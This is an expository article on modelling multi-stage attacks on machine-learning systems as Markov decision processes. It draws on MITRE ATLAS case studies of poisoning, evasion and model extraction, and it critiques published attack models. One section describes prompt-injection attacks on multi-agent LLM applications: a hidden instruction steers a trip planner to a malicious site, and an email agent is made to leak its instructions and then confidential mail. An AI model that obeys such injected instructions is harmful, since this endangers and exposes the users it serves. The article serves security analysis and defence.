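# Markov decision processes as models of multi-stage attacks on machine-learning systems

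## What is a Markov decision process, and why use one for attacks on machine-learning systems?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, a decision-maker is in some situation and chooses an action, which influences but does not fully determine the next situation. Engineers use MDPs to manage stock, steer robots and route network traffic. In computer security, the decision-maker can be the defender or the attacker. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) takes the defender's side and treats the response to an intrusion as a problem of optimal control. An attacker who wants to steal, corrupt or fool a machine-learning model often has to complete several steps first, any of which may fail. An MDP lets an analyst calculate how much the whole attack is worth to the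 attacker and which actions would serve the attacker best.

### The parts of the model

The states of an MDP are the situations the decision-maker can be in, such as "outside the network" or "holding a copy of the model". The actions are the moves available in each state. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state after taking a given action in a given state. Rewards are numbers for what the decision-maker gains or, if negative, loses at each step. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

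The Markov assumption, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the attacker reached that state. The analyst can still account for the past by including whatever matters about it in the state. For example, if three failed logins lock an account, the state has to include the number of failures so far.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. To solve an MDP is to find a policy with the highest value, and the standard tool is the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the American mathematician Richard Bellman. If V(s) stands for the value of state s under the best policy, then

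V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. In words: the best one can do from here is to pick the action with the highest average of immediate reward plus discounted value of wherever one ends up.

The equation has V on both sides, so value iteration solves it by repeated approximation. The analyst starts with a guess for every state, usually zero, uses the right-hand side to compute new values, and repeats the calculation with those values until they stop changing. If the guesses start at zero, the first sweep through the states gives what the attacker can gain in one step, and the second gives what the attacker can gain in two. As long as γ is below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error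 by at most γ, so the values converge to the same result whatever the first guess was. The best policy then takes an action that achieves the maximum in each state.

The smallest useful example has one step. An attacker tries something that succeeds with probability p and pays G, after which the operation is over. A failure costs nothing and leaves everything as it was, so the attacker tries again. The value of being in this position is therefore

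V = pG + (1 − p)γV, which gives V = pG / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.2, G = 10 and γ = 0.9, V is 2 / 0.28, or about 7.14. A single attempt would be worth only 2, so most of the value comes from being able to retry. Value iteration converges to the same figure, giving 2 after the first sweep, 3.44 after the second, 4.48 after the third and 6.88 after the tenth.

With γ = 1, the formula reduces to V = G for any p above zero. An attacker who can retry forever, with no penalty for failure or delay, eventually succeeds, so the difficulty of the step doesn't affect the value. Now suppose that γ is 0.9 again and each attempt also carries a 10% risk that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of being free to try again falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and the value falls to 2 / 0.37, or about 5.41. The risk of being stopped and the preference for early gains both reduce the weight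 given to future attempts, which matters when interpreting a published model that has a discount factor but no detection, or the reverse.

### Attacks on machine learning

Machine-learning systems have the weaknesses of the ordinary computers they run on, as well as some of their own. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, distinguish poisoning, evasion, extraction and inference attacks.

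In poisoning, the attacker adds false data to the training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, sometimes only when a hidden trigger appears. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations. Users coordinated to feed it racist and offensive language, partly through a "repeat after me" function, and Tay began to use such language unprompted with innocent users.

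In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model without interfering with its training. The input still looks normal, but the model misclassifies it, for example by labeling a malicious file as harmless or mistaking one person's face for another's.

Extraction means querying a model repeatedly and training a substitute to imitate its outputs. In another case in the catalogue, researchers ran malware and clean files through a Kaspersky antimalware product, labelled each file with the product's classification, and trained a proxy model on the labels. They then altered malware until the proxy failed to detect it, and most of the altered files also evaded the real product. Attackers often use extraction as a step towards evasion in this way, so the two are hard to discuss separately.

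In an inference attack, the attacker also queries the model, but tries to learn from its responses what data it was trained on. This may expose private information.

Real operations mix these techniques with ordinary intrusion. In one exercise, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, aimed to disrupt an internal Azure cloud service, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. MITRE divides the operation into eight steps and assigns each one to a tactic, a stage of an attack named for its purpose.

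| Step | What the red team did | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance |
| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | Initial Access |
| 3 | Found the model file and the necessary training data | Collection |
| 4 | Took both out of the network by traditional means | Exfiltration |
| 5 | Crafted evasive inputs offline, using the stolen model and data | AI Attack Staging |
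| 6 | Reached the live model through an exposed programming interface | AI Model Access |
| 7 | Submitted the inputs to check that they worked in production | AI Attack Staging |
| 8 | Replayed them and achieved the evasion | Impact |

The first four steps could be part of any data theft. They matter to the machine-learning attack because they gave the team the model file, so the team didn't need to extract the model by imitating its answers. The theft did not achieve any of the team's goals by itself and was useful only because it made step 8 easier.

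In another case, a red team attacked a commercial face-identification service without stealing its model. The team gained access through a valid account, queried the service to learn which identities it could recognise, and built a proxy model from open data. It then optimised a visual pattern against the proxy and printed the pattern as a physical patch that made the service misidentify people.

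### MITRE ATLAS

The steps in models of this kind usually come from ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, organised it like ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE says the contents are based on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. Tactics are an attacker's goals, techniques are the ways of achieving them, and each case study lists the techniques somebody used, in order.

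The 2026.07 release has sixteen tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, from Reconnaissance to Impact. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers any way of reaching the model, from a public interface to full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation such as training a proxy, poisoning the target or crafting inputs.

The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version, and MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, that October. By August 2026, the security company Expel reported 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques in *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that much of the new material concerns language models and AI agents. It also describes a move to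 monthly releases and a knowledge graph for exploring and querying the entries. Any published model that takes its actions from ATLAS therefore depends on a particular version, which should be stated.

Each technique now carries a maturity label of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. MITRE defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, and "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The labels do not measure the probability of success, since a technique that has occurred in a real incident may still fail nine times out of ten.

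The ATLAS catalogue is also incomplete. Foundjem and colleagues assembled 93 distinct threats, of which 26 came from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They used a language model to extract the details from the papers, so the count may not be exact. Still, an analyst who limits the modelled attacker to the moves in ATLAS will never find the best attack if it uses a move from outside the catalogue.

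### What an MDP adds to a list of stages

A record of an attack's stages shows only one way the attack can go. The Azure record covers one successful operation, so each step leads to exactly one next step, and there is no entry for a locked account or an export blocked by a filter. The record also contains no probabilities. The order of tactics can vary too. The Azure team did some of its staging before it reached the live model and some after. The face-identification team reached the model early, by querying it, and again at the end, by placing the patch in front of a camera.

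Attack trees go further. An analyst puts the attacker's goal at the root and the subgoals that would achieve it below, joined by "and" or "or". For example, stealing the model and building a proxy would be alternatives under "obtain something to practise on". The analyst can then assign a cost or probability to each leaf and calculate the cheapest or most likely combination. But a basic tree doesn't represent the attacker's situation after each move. It cannot easily show that a failed theft leaves the attacker inside the network and free to try something else, or that the failure has raised an alarm and made every later move riskier.

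An MDP can represent all this, and a small example with invented numbers shows how doing so changes the answer. An attacker inside a network wants to evade a model, which earns a reward of 10. One option is to send altered inputs blindly, with a 10% chance of success per attempt. The other is to try to steal the model file, which works 20% of the time and earns no reward, but with the file each evasion attempt succeeds 80% of the time. Failed attempts have no penalty except lost time, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

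By the retry formula, holding the file is worth 8 / 0.82, or about 9.76. Going for the file is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 9.76 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 6.27, while blind attempts are worth 1 / 0.19, or about 5.26. The attacker should therefore steal the file first, although that step earns nothing and an attacker who looked only at the next reward would never take it. With the same victim but a more impatient attacker (γ = 0.5), theft is worth about 1.48 and blind attempts about 1.82, so blind attempts are the better choice. The best plan thus depends on the attacker's attitude to delay, which a list of stages cannot represent.

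A drawback of using a Markov decision process is that someone has to supply the transition probabilities and rewards, and there is seldom a good source for these numbers for attacks on machine learning.

### Where the idea came from

The use of MDPs to model intrusions predates the current interest in attacking AI. It grew out of work on attack graphs, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker can take and the conditions each step requires and creates. Around 2000, red teams still drew these graphs by hand. In a November 2001 talk, the computer scientist Jha proposed using MDPs to handle attack graphs in which only some steps have known probabilities. Jha, Sheyner and Wing gave the full treatment in 2002 in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*.

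Their graphs came from a model checker, a program that searches a formal description of a system for ways to violate a stated property. If the property is "the intruder never gains administrator rights on this machine", each violation is a successful attack, and all the violations together form the attack graph. They then divided the graph's states into two kinds. In a chance state, the probabilities of the next steps are known. In a choice state, they are unknown, and the calculation assumes that the intruder takes the step that is best for him. Success states have value 1, a choice state takes the highest value among its successors, and a chance state takes the average of its successors' values, weighted by probability. Value iteration computes these values. Because the model has no discounting or costs, the value of a state is the probability that an intruder who starts there will succeed.

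In this scheme, a choice state represents either a decision by the intruder or an event for which nobody has data. In both cases, the calculation assumes the outcome that is best for the intruder. This is sensible for a worst-case estimate, but the resulting probability can be well above what a real intruder would achieve.

Jha and colleagues tried the method on a network of two machines behind a firewall, with a detection system monitoring traffic between them and the outside world. The intruder wanted administrator rights on the database machine without being detected. Each of four attack steps had a probability of succeeding undetected: 0.2 for an overflow attack on the remote-login service, 0.5 for an attack through file transfer, 0.05 for a remote login and 0.8 for an overflow attack on the machine itself. The researchers called these probabilities "imaginary". The intruder's calculated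 chance of undetected success was 0.2. The best plan was to break into the other machine first and attack the database machine from there, because the detection system could not monitor traffic between the two.

They then compared two defences. A detector on the database machine lowered the intruder's chance of success to 0.16, and a second network detector between the machines lowered it to 0.025. The first figure equals 0.2 × 0.8, which fits an intruder who keeps to the old plan but must now also get the local overflow past the new detector. The second equals 0.5 × 0.05, the chances for file transfer and remote login, which suggests that the intruder does better to attack the database machine directly when traffic between the machines is monitored. If so, the calculation measures only the protection that remains after the intruder changes plans, which can't be found by removing a single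 path from a diagram.

Carlson, Turnquist and Nozick (2004) soon added financial loss and the risk of detection to these models in *Expected Losses, Insurability, and Benefits from Reducing Vulnerability to Attacks*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They credited Jha, Sheyner, Wing and their co-workers with introducing MDPs for attacks whose path depends on chance. In their model, the attacker moves through a network of valuable points, risking detection on the way, and tries to inflict the greatest expected loss on the owner. After each successful break-in, the attacker can stop, and does so when the risk of detection outweighs the further damage within reach. Carlson and colleagues acknowledged that a terrorist might not care about being caught, but said the model also covers this case if the attacker's penalty for detection is set to zero.

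## What should count as a state, an action and a transition?

Jha and colleagues took their states from a model checker, and Carlson and colleagues took theirs from a network of valuable points. An attacker can also make progress against a machine-learning system by stealing a model file, corrupting part of a training set or building a surrogate model (the attacker's own copy or approximation of the victim model). The analyst has to decide which of these the state should record. If the best plan depends on something missing from the state, the calculation cannot find that plan.

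### Three ways to define the state

The simplest choice is to define the state as the tactic that the attacker completed last. With the current ATLAS catalogue, this gives sixteen states, plus a start state and perhaps an end state for attackers who get caught. Older versions give fourteen, which is still the count in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026). Podtopelny and Vetrov, whose models the next section examines, model attacks at the level of tactics.

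Such a model is easy to compare with an ATLAS case study, but it leaves out most of what determines the attacker's chances of success. Two attackers who have just completed Collection are in the same state even if one has the model file and the other has a list of user names. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) also notes that attackers can skip forward and backward through the ATLAS tactics and repeat steps. If an attacker inside the network does more reconnaissance, a model that records only the last tactic puts them in the same state as an attacker who has not broken in yet. Recording every tactic completed so far would solve that problem, but it would create 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations and still not show what the attacker gained from each tactic.

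The state can instead be the set of facts that the attacker has made true, such as "has a valid account", "can query the model", "holds the training data" or "has built a surrogate". Later steps depend on these facts, regardless of the order in which the attacker made them true. The weakness is that each fact must be either true or false, even when the underlying achievement is a matter of degree. A surrogate may agree with the victim on 60% of inputs or on 95%, so the analyst has to pick a threshold above which it counts as built.

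A third option is to use the victim model's internal condition as the state, described either by its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or by a summary such as its error rate on inputs that carry a hidden trigger. Models of poisoning use the parameters because each batch of bad data shifts the victim a little. This choice can represent partial success and recovery when the owner retrains on clean data, but it leaves out how the attacker got write access to the data. Parameters are also real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible states, and an outside attacker can rarely observe the parameters. To model a whole operation, an analyst can combine the approaches, using facts to describe the attacker's access and a coarse measure to describe the victim's condition.

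Actions can also be modeled at different levels of detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models criminals who use AI, not attacks on AI, but its reasons for keeping a step at the level of a tactic apply here too. It leaves Reconnaissance as a single step because success is close to certain, and Initial Access because the scenario contains only one technique. In an MDP, splitting a tactic into techniques is worthwhile when they differ in cost, risk, chance of success or what they give the attacker.

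A transition also needs a defined duration. One step usually stands for one attempt, so the model applies the discount factor γ once, whether the action is a week-long theft or a one-second query. The analyst can correct this by setting γ for a fixed period, such as one hour, and raising it to the number of hours each action takes.

### The Markov property and the size of the state

Whether the Markov assumption holds depends on how the states are chosen. In the earlier example, an evasion attempt succeeds 80% of the time with the stolen model file and 10% of the time without it. Suppose the state is only "has reached AI Attack Staging", and half of the attackers who get there hold the file. Their first attempts succeed 45% of the time on average. Only 18% of the attackers who fail hold the file, so second attempts succeed just 23% of the time. The chance of success therefore depends on earlier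 failures even though the state is the same, which violates the Markov assumption.

The error carries over to the values. If the analyst enters 45% for every attempt, with a reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the retry formula gives about 8.91, but the correct average over the two groups is 7.51. The 45% also depends on how many attackers chose to steal the file first, which is the choice the analyst wanted to calculate, so it is not a property of the victim or its defences.

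As with the count of failed logins, adding the missing information to the state fixes the problem. Here, that information is the fact "holds the model file". Each addition multiplies the number of states. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the attacker can send at most 100 queries, the state also needs a counter of remaining queries, from 0 to 100, which raises the total to 1,024 × 101 = 103,424. Value iteration can still handle that on an ordinary computer. With twenty facts and the same counter, there are about 106 million states.

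### From an attack graph to an MDP

Attack graphs are a natural source of facts and actions. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) describes MulVAL, an open-source tool that builds such graphs by logical deduction. Tayouri and colleagues found 938 publications that mention MulVAL and 38 that extend it with new rules. A MulVAL graph has nodes for facts about the system, for the attacker's actions and for the privileges those actions yield. An action requires all the facts and privileges that lead into it, while a privilege requires only one of the actions that lead into it.

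Some older attack graphs had a node for each state of the entire network, so their size could grow exponentially. MulVAL avoids this by assuming monotonicity, which means that a successful attack step never destroys the preconditions of another. The attacker therefore never loses privileges, and the graph can list each one once. Tayouri and colleagues trace the assumption to work by Ammann and others in 2002.

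To turn such a graph into an MDP, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Make each privilege a yes-or-no entry in the state. Leave out facts about the system that nobody can change during the attack.
2. Make each action node an action, available only in states where all its preconditions hold. If two actions lead to the same privilege, keep both, since one may be riskier or less likely to work.
3. Apply purely logical consequences at once. An attacker who can read the model file also knows the model and needs no further attempt.
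4. Give each action a chance of success. Success adds the privilege, and failure leaves the state as it was or leads to detection.
5. Attach a reward to the goal, end the attack there, and delete any states that the attacker cannot reach from the start.

The graph supplies most of the first two steps. It does not represent failed attempts, so the analyst has to decide what happens when an attempt fails.

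### An attack graph for a machine-learning system

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, extended MulVAL to machine learning. Existing versions treated a training set like any other file, so an attack graph could show that an attacker could alter it, but not that this would change the decisions of a model on another machine. Bitton and colleagues added entries for the parts of a production system, from the store of training data to the service that returns predictions, and for the attacker's access and knowledge.

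They also wrote rules that connect these entries to attacks. Evasion by repeated queries has five preconditions: a malicious actor, a model, a weakness to evasion, query access and knowledge of the model's task. Poisoning using a surrogate has ten, including write access to the training data and labels, and an owner who keeps retraining the model.

Bitton and colleagues scored the severity of attacks by asking eight experts to compare attributes in pairs, for example which of two kinds of access is harder to obtain. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Evasion and extraction attacks that need only queries ranked among the most severe, while poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker must be able to write to the training set.

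The demonstration used one simplified network with eight components, two of them firewalls. To keep the graph readable, Bitton and colleagues considered only evasion as a goal and only two machine-learning techniques. The demonstration therefore gives little evidence of how well the method would work on a real company's systems. The graph contained two paths. On one, the attacker queries the public prediction service until an altered input evades the model. On the other, the attacker takes over a web server, uses a database flaw to write to the store of training data, and poisons the model.

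Bitton and colleagues multiplied the probabilities along each path by a score for the impact. The query path scored 0.61 × 0.33, or about 0.2, and the poisoning path scored 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or about 0.1, so they recommended dealing with the query path first. The 0.35 is doubtful because the worked example assigns it to a poisoning attack with "low" performance, but the general formula gives 0.35 for high performance and 0.71 for low. With 0.71, the poisoning path would also score about 0.2.

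The MDP for the same network is very small. The privileges that matter are control of the web server and write access to the training data, and the attacker needs the first to get the second. The MDP therefore has four states: neither privilege, control of the server only, both privileges, and the end state.

| State | Action | Chance of success | Next state after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Evade the model by queries | 0.61 | Evasion (end) |
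| Outside | Exploit the web server | 0.71 | Server held |
| Server held | Exploit the database flaw | 0.61 | Training data writable |
| Training data writable | Poison the model | 0.35 | Evasion (end) |

Querying remains possible from the two middle states. Suppose the impact scores are the attacker's rewards, γ is 0.9 and a failed attempt only causes delay. The query path then has a value of about 0.31 and the poisoning path about 0.41, which reverses the original ranking. Multiplying along a path allows only one attempt at each step, but this attacker can keep trying. Retrying helps most on a path with several uncertain steps and a larger reward at the end. With γ = 0.8, delay matters more, and the query path again has the higher value, at 0.29 compared with 0.25.

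Whether retries should help depends on what the probabilities mean. If 0.35 is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, a second attempt has the same chance. If it is the chance that the attack works on this victim at all, an attacker who fails once will fail again, so the state has to record which actions have failed. With that change and γ = 0.9, querying first is worth 0.23 and starting on the poisoning path is worth 0.22, even if the attacker switches to the other option after a failure. The probabilities in this example come from three-level ratings such as "low" and "medium", which fit either meaning.

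The MDP may also need to represent time. In the demonstration, the owner retrains the model every hour, so poisoned data has no effect until the next retraining. The graph records only that retraining happens. If the defender might find and remove the bad data before then, the analyst has to add a state in which the attacker has planted the data and is waiting.

### Applications built from AI agents

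In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents, each a language model with tools, pass work to one another. Their entries specify which agents receive the user's input, produce the output or can reach outside services, and how data flows between agents. Other entries identify the language model behind each agent and any missing protections, such as an input filter. To supply information about weaknesses, they started a database with 44 records covering 37 versions of language models. They drew on three papers and their own attacks, and recorded success rates where available.

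ATAG was tried on two applications, both running on GPT-4o-mini. The first was a trip planner with three agents in a row. An instruction hidden in the request told the planner to favour a malicious website, the research agent visited that website, and the final itinerary sent the traveller to a dangerous place. The second application answered emails. The attacker's first message made one agent reveal its hidden instructions in the reply. The attacker then used those instructions to write a second message that made the application search the mailbox for confidential emails and send back extracts.

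ATAG produced graphs that contained both attacks, but Gandhi and colleagues had written the rules specifically for these scenarios. The test therefore shows that MulVAL's language can describe such attacks, but not whether ATAG would find one that its users had not thought of. Gandhi and colleagues left ATAG's performance on larger applications to future work.

Turning these graphs into an MDP takes an extra step, because many of ATAG's derived entries describe possibilities, such as "this agent is vulnerable to prompt injection". The state of an MDP should record whether the agent has accepted the attacker's instruction. The monotonicity assumption also fits agents poorly, because an instruction in short-term memory disappears when the run ends, and the attacker loses that foothold. ATAG distinguishes short-term memory from long-term memory, which lasts across runs, but its rules for the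 two attacks don't use this distinction. An MDP can represent the loss of a foothold with a transition that turns a fact from true back to false.

### Keeping the model solvable

Converting an attack graph into an MDP loses much of the compactness that made attack graphs practical. A graph needs only twenty nodes to represent twenty privileges, but the MDP may need a value for each of about a million combinations. If the facts only accumulate, the analyst can work backwards from the end of the attack, solving each state once with the retry formula. If the attacker can lose facts, as with an agent's short-term memory, the calculation generally needs repeated sweeps over the states.

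Restricting the actions can reduce the work. Prytula and Kupershtein (2026), in *Modeling Cyberattack Scenarios as a Markov Decision Process*, allow an action only when the attack graph's "and" and "or" conditions permit it. They tested this with a program that learns by trial and error on randomly generated graphs of ordinary cyberattacks. They report that the restriction shortened the average time to compromise, made results less variable and raised the share of successful attacks. The gains were largest on long attacks with many "and" conditions, where an unrestricted learner wastes most of its attempts on moves that cannot work.

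Removing impossible moves does not make the model less accurate, provided the conditions are correct. But if the conditions wrongly rule out a shortcut, the model makes the victim look safer than it is. An analyst who also removes possible moves that seem unwise takes a larger risk, because the purpose of the calculation is to determine which moves are unwise.

Another way is to group states. This is harmless when all the states in a group offer the same actions, with the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each of the other groups. For example, five identical servers give 32 combinations of "held" and "not held", but if only the number held matters, six states are enough. Grouping by phase, such as "inside the network" or "ready to attack the model", rarely meets this condition, because attackers in the same phase hold different things. This kind of grouping caused the overestimate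 of 8.91 instead of 7.51.

An analyst can reduce the number of states by storing a counter less precisely. Recording the remaining queries in ranges of ten, with a separate value for none, shrinks the 103,424 states to 11,264. Because the model no longer contains the exact number of queries left, a common remedy is to give each query a one-in-ten chance of moving the attacker to the next lower range. An attacker with ten queries left may then run out after one, or still have some after twenty. That may be acceptable for a rough estimate of an extraction attack, but not for finding the best moment to stop querying.

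### The order of stages in recorded attacks

Modellers can check these choices against records of past attacks. Suchkov (2024), in *The lifecycle of cyberattacks on machine learning system vulnerabilities*, used data on attacks against well-known systems to define a set of life-cycle stages and identify the vulnerabilities that attackers target at each stage. The set can be complete only for the attacks in that data, though Suchkov calls it complete, and MITRE has since added tactics to ATLAS.

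Foundjem and colleagues looked at the order of the tactics. In an ATLAS case about the poisoning of VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, the attackers acquired their tools, prepared the manipulated data (AI Attack Staging), gained access (Initial Access) and then secured lasting access. AI Attack Staging thus came before Initial Access, although ATLAS lists it near the end. In four of the twelve cases from the AI Incident Database, all involving prompt injection, the attackers had access to the model before the step that counts as Initial Access.

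Many of the recorded attacks are also short. The twelve incidents involve between one and five tactics each, and half involve no more than two. The attacks in the fourteen research papers that Foundjem and colleagues coded in the same way involve two or three tactics, and thirteen begin with AI Attack Staging. These attacks are short partly because the researchers didn't need to break into anything. The incidents are also a mixed set. Foundjem and colleagues list no target model for one of them, the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund.

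The frequencies with which one tactic follows another in such records are poor estimates of transition probabilities. The twelve incidents contain only 23 moves between tactics. Their coding has twelve tactics, which allows 132 different moves from one to another, and only ten of these occur. More cases would help with that, but the frequencies would still reflect what attackers chose to do next, which solving the MDP is supposed to determine. An analyst could learn little from them about how often an attempted step fails. The records are more useful for testing the state space. If a recorded attack follows an order that the model forbids, the analyst has left out an action or added a condition that real attackers don't face.

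## What do the published stage-by-stage models of attacks on AI contain, and do they hold up?

Igor Vetrov and Vladislav Podtopelny, who work at two universities in Kaliningrad, have published several MDPs that model an attack on an AI system stage by stage. They take the stages from ATLAS and from the threat-assessment method of FSTEC, the Russian agency that regulates information security. The papers describe the states, actions, probabilities and rewards in enough detail to check whether they are consistent with each other and whether the conclusions follow.

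### Two modes of attack

*Features of using Markov decision-making processes when modeling attacks* (Vetrov and Podtopelny, 2024) distinguishes two modes. In "on-time" mode, the attacker acts while a defender watches and responds. In "off-time" mode, an auditor works out the attacker's best plan in advance, and only the attacker's actions change the system.

The on-time model covers an attacker who supplies training data to a system that screens its sources. According to Podtopelny's conference paper on the same model, the system compares incoming data with a control sample. If they match, it trusts the source and filters its later data less strictly. An attacker can therefore send genuine data first and false data later.

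The on-time model has four states. In controlled interaction, the system filters what the attacker sends. In legitimate interaction, the attacker harmlessly exchanges ordinary data with the system. In trusted interaction, the system no longer distinguishes harmful data from legitimate data. In the blocked state, the system refuses the attacker's data. The attacker can deceive the system, cooperate by sending legitimate data, or roll back to an earlier state. Vetrov and Podtopelny credit a similar approach to an earlier model of social engineering in *Markov Decision Process for Modeling Social Engineering Attacks* (Abri, Zheng and colleagues, 2022).

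The off-time model also has four states: reconnaissance, preparation, compromise and the goal. Vetrov and Podtopelny obtained them by merging ATLAS tactics that have similar functions. They solved both models by value iteration, with a cap on the number of rounds (1,000, for example).

They set γ at 0.9 so that a long series of ineffective actions does not add up to a high value. Podtopelny (2024), in *Investigation of the Specifics of Modeling Computer Attacks*, a paper on ordinary network attacks, also uses γ to represent the attacker's impatience and the risk of interruption. In on-time mode, the blocked state already represents much of that risk, so an analyst who also lowers γ to account for blocking counts that risk twice.

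In the off-time mode, the attacker is an expert with the best tools who knows everything about the target and faces fixed defences. In the on-time mode, the attacker gets feedback from the system, can lose progress and does not always choose the best action. Vetrov and Podtopelny represent these imperfections by adding actions that depart from the best path, such as rolling back.

However, adding actions cannot make an attacker less competent, because the equations take the maximum over all actions. The attacker can ignore an extra action, and will roll back only when that is the best move. To model a less competent attacker, the analyst would have to remove actions, or write a policy that contains mistakes and calculate its value without maximising.

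### The order of the rewards

Vetrov and Podtopelny give two rankings of the rewards for moving between states. The table lists each from highest to lowest. In the on-time ranking, the rewards in places 4 to 6 may be equal, as may those in places 7 and 8.

| Place | On-time move | Off-time move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled → trusted | Reconnaissance → compromise |
| 2 | Legitimate → trusted | Preparation → compromise |
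| 3 | Legitimate → controlled | Preparation → reconnaissance |
| 4 | Controlled → controlled | Reconnaissance → reconnaissance |
| 5 | Controlled → legitimate | Reconnaissance → preparation |
| 6 | Trusted → trusted | Compromise → compromise |
| 7 | Trusted → controlled | Compromise → reconnaissance |
| 8 | Trusted → legitimate | Compromise → preparation |
| 9 | Controlled → blocked | Reconnaissance → goal |

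The two columns contain the same ranking with different names. In the off-time column, reconnaissance replaces controlled interaction, preparation replaces legitimate interaction, compromise replaces trusted interaction, and the goal replaces the blocked state. The off-time ranking puts a move into the goal last, even though reaching the goal is the purpose of the attack. This is probably because the goal took the place of the blocked state, which is the worst outcome for an on-time attacker.

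The off-time ranking also omits the move from compromise to the goal, which is how the attack would normally end. If that move also ranked last and all the rewards were positive, the attacker would never finish, because circling among the earlier states would bring a larger reward at every step and could go on forever.

The equations also conflict with the on-time ranking. The highest reward is for moving from controlled to trusted interaction, but the equation for the controlled state does not include that move. In the equation for legitimate interaction, the system can reach the controlled state only by rolling back. Vetrov and Podtopelny say that rolling back should earn nothing or incur a penalty, yet the move from legitimate to controlled interaction ranks third.

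In the paper's description, the off-time model has no arcs for rolling back, because an attacker whose plan fails needs a different plan. But the equations for preparation and compromise both include rolling back to reconnaissance. The equations also label compromise T6, while the list of states labels it T7. These look like editing errors, but anyone who programmed the equations as printed would solve a different model from the one in the text.

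More seriously, the on-time model's ranking rewards changes in trust but does not separately reward getting false data accepted. The conference paper assigns deception a higher cost than cooperation, and its probability rules make trust more likely after cooperation and suspicion more likely after deception. If cooperation wins trust more often, leads to blocking less often and has a lower cost, and the reward otherwise depends only on the states before and after the move, the attacker has no reason to deceive.

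The notation allows the reward to depend on the action too, so an analyst can fill this gap. Suppose the attacker gets a reward of 10 if the system accepts false data, and sending false data ends the attack whether or not the system accepts it. The system accepts false data from a trusted source 60% of the time and from an untrusted one 20% of the time. Sending legitimate data gives a reward of −1 and wins trust half the time. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is 2 for deceiving at once and (−1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 6) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 3.09, for cooperating until trusted and then deceiving. The attacker should therefore win trust first, which is the behaviour Vetrov and Podtopelny wanted to describe.

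### Learning an attack by trial and error

In the paper on network attacks, Podtopelny calls the two modes "on-line" and "off-line". He recommends value iteration for off-line mode, where the analyst knows the whole model, and Q-learning for on-line mode. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the results of repeated attempts, so it does not need a table of probabilities.

He tested this on ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another machine on a local network. He compared four rules for choosing which action the learning program tries next. The greedy rule always takes the action that looks best so far. The ε-greedy rule usually does the same but sometimes picks at random. Softmax tries every action but favors the ones that look better. The upper-confidence-bound rule gives extra weight to actions whose value is still uncertain. The greedy and upper-confidence-bound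 rules got caught in loops, so he set a limit of 3,000 steps. The ε-greedy and softmax rules produced the same policy, and he names softmax as the best.

This result shows how to train the program, not which attack is better, since the two rules with enough exploration led to the same attack. The loops are more informative for modellers. Podtopelny warns that an attack model without a final state can loop, and rolling back creates paths for this. Before trusting a learned attack, an analyst should check that finishing earns more reward than repeating a rewarded step.

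### Tactics as states

Podtopelny (2024), in *Features of modeling the attacks on the machine learning model*, uses a more detailed model in which each state represents a tactic the attacker has completed. He calls the ten tactics ATLAS tactics, but their number and much of their wording match the FSTEC list in his paper on network attacks. He applies the approach to a neural network and a support-vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with the widest possible margin.

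The attack on the neural network uses the fast gradient sign method. The attacker calculates how the network's error changes with each part of the input, then shifts the input slightly in the direction that increases the error. Podtopelny tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen data vectors. An ordinary network's performance dropped sharply, while a generative adversarial network retrained to expect such attacks withstood changes of up to 20% of the original data.

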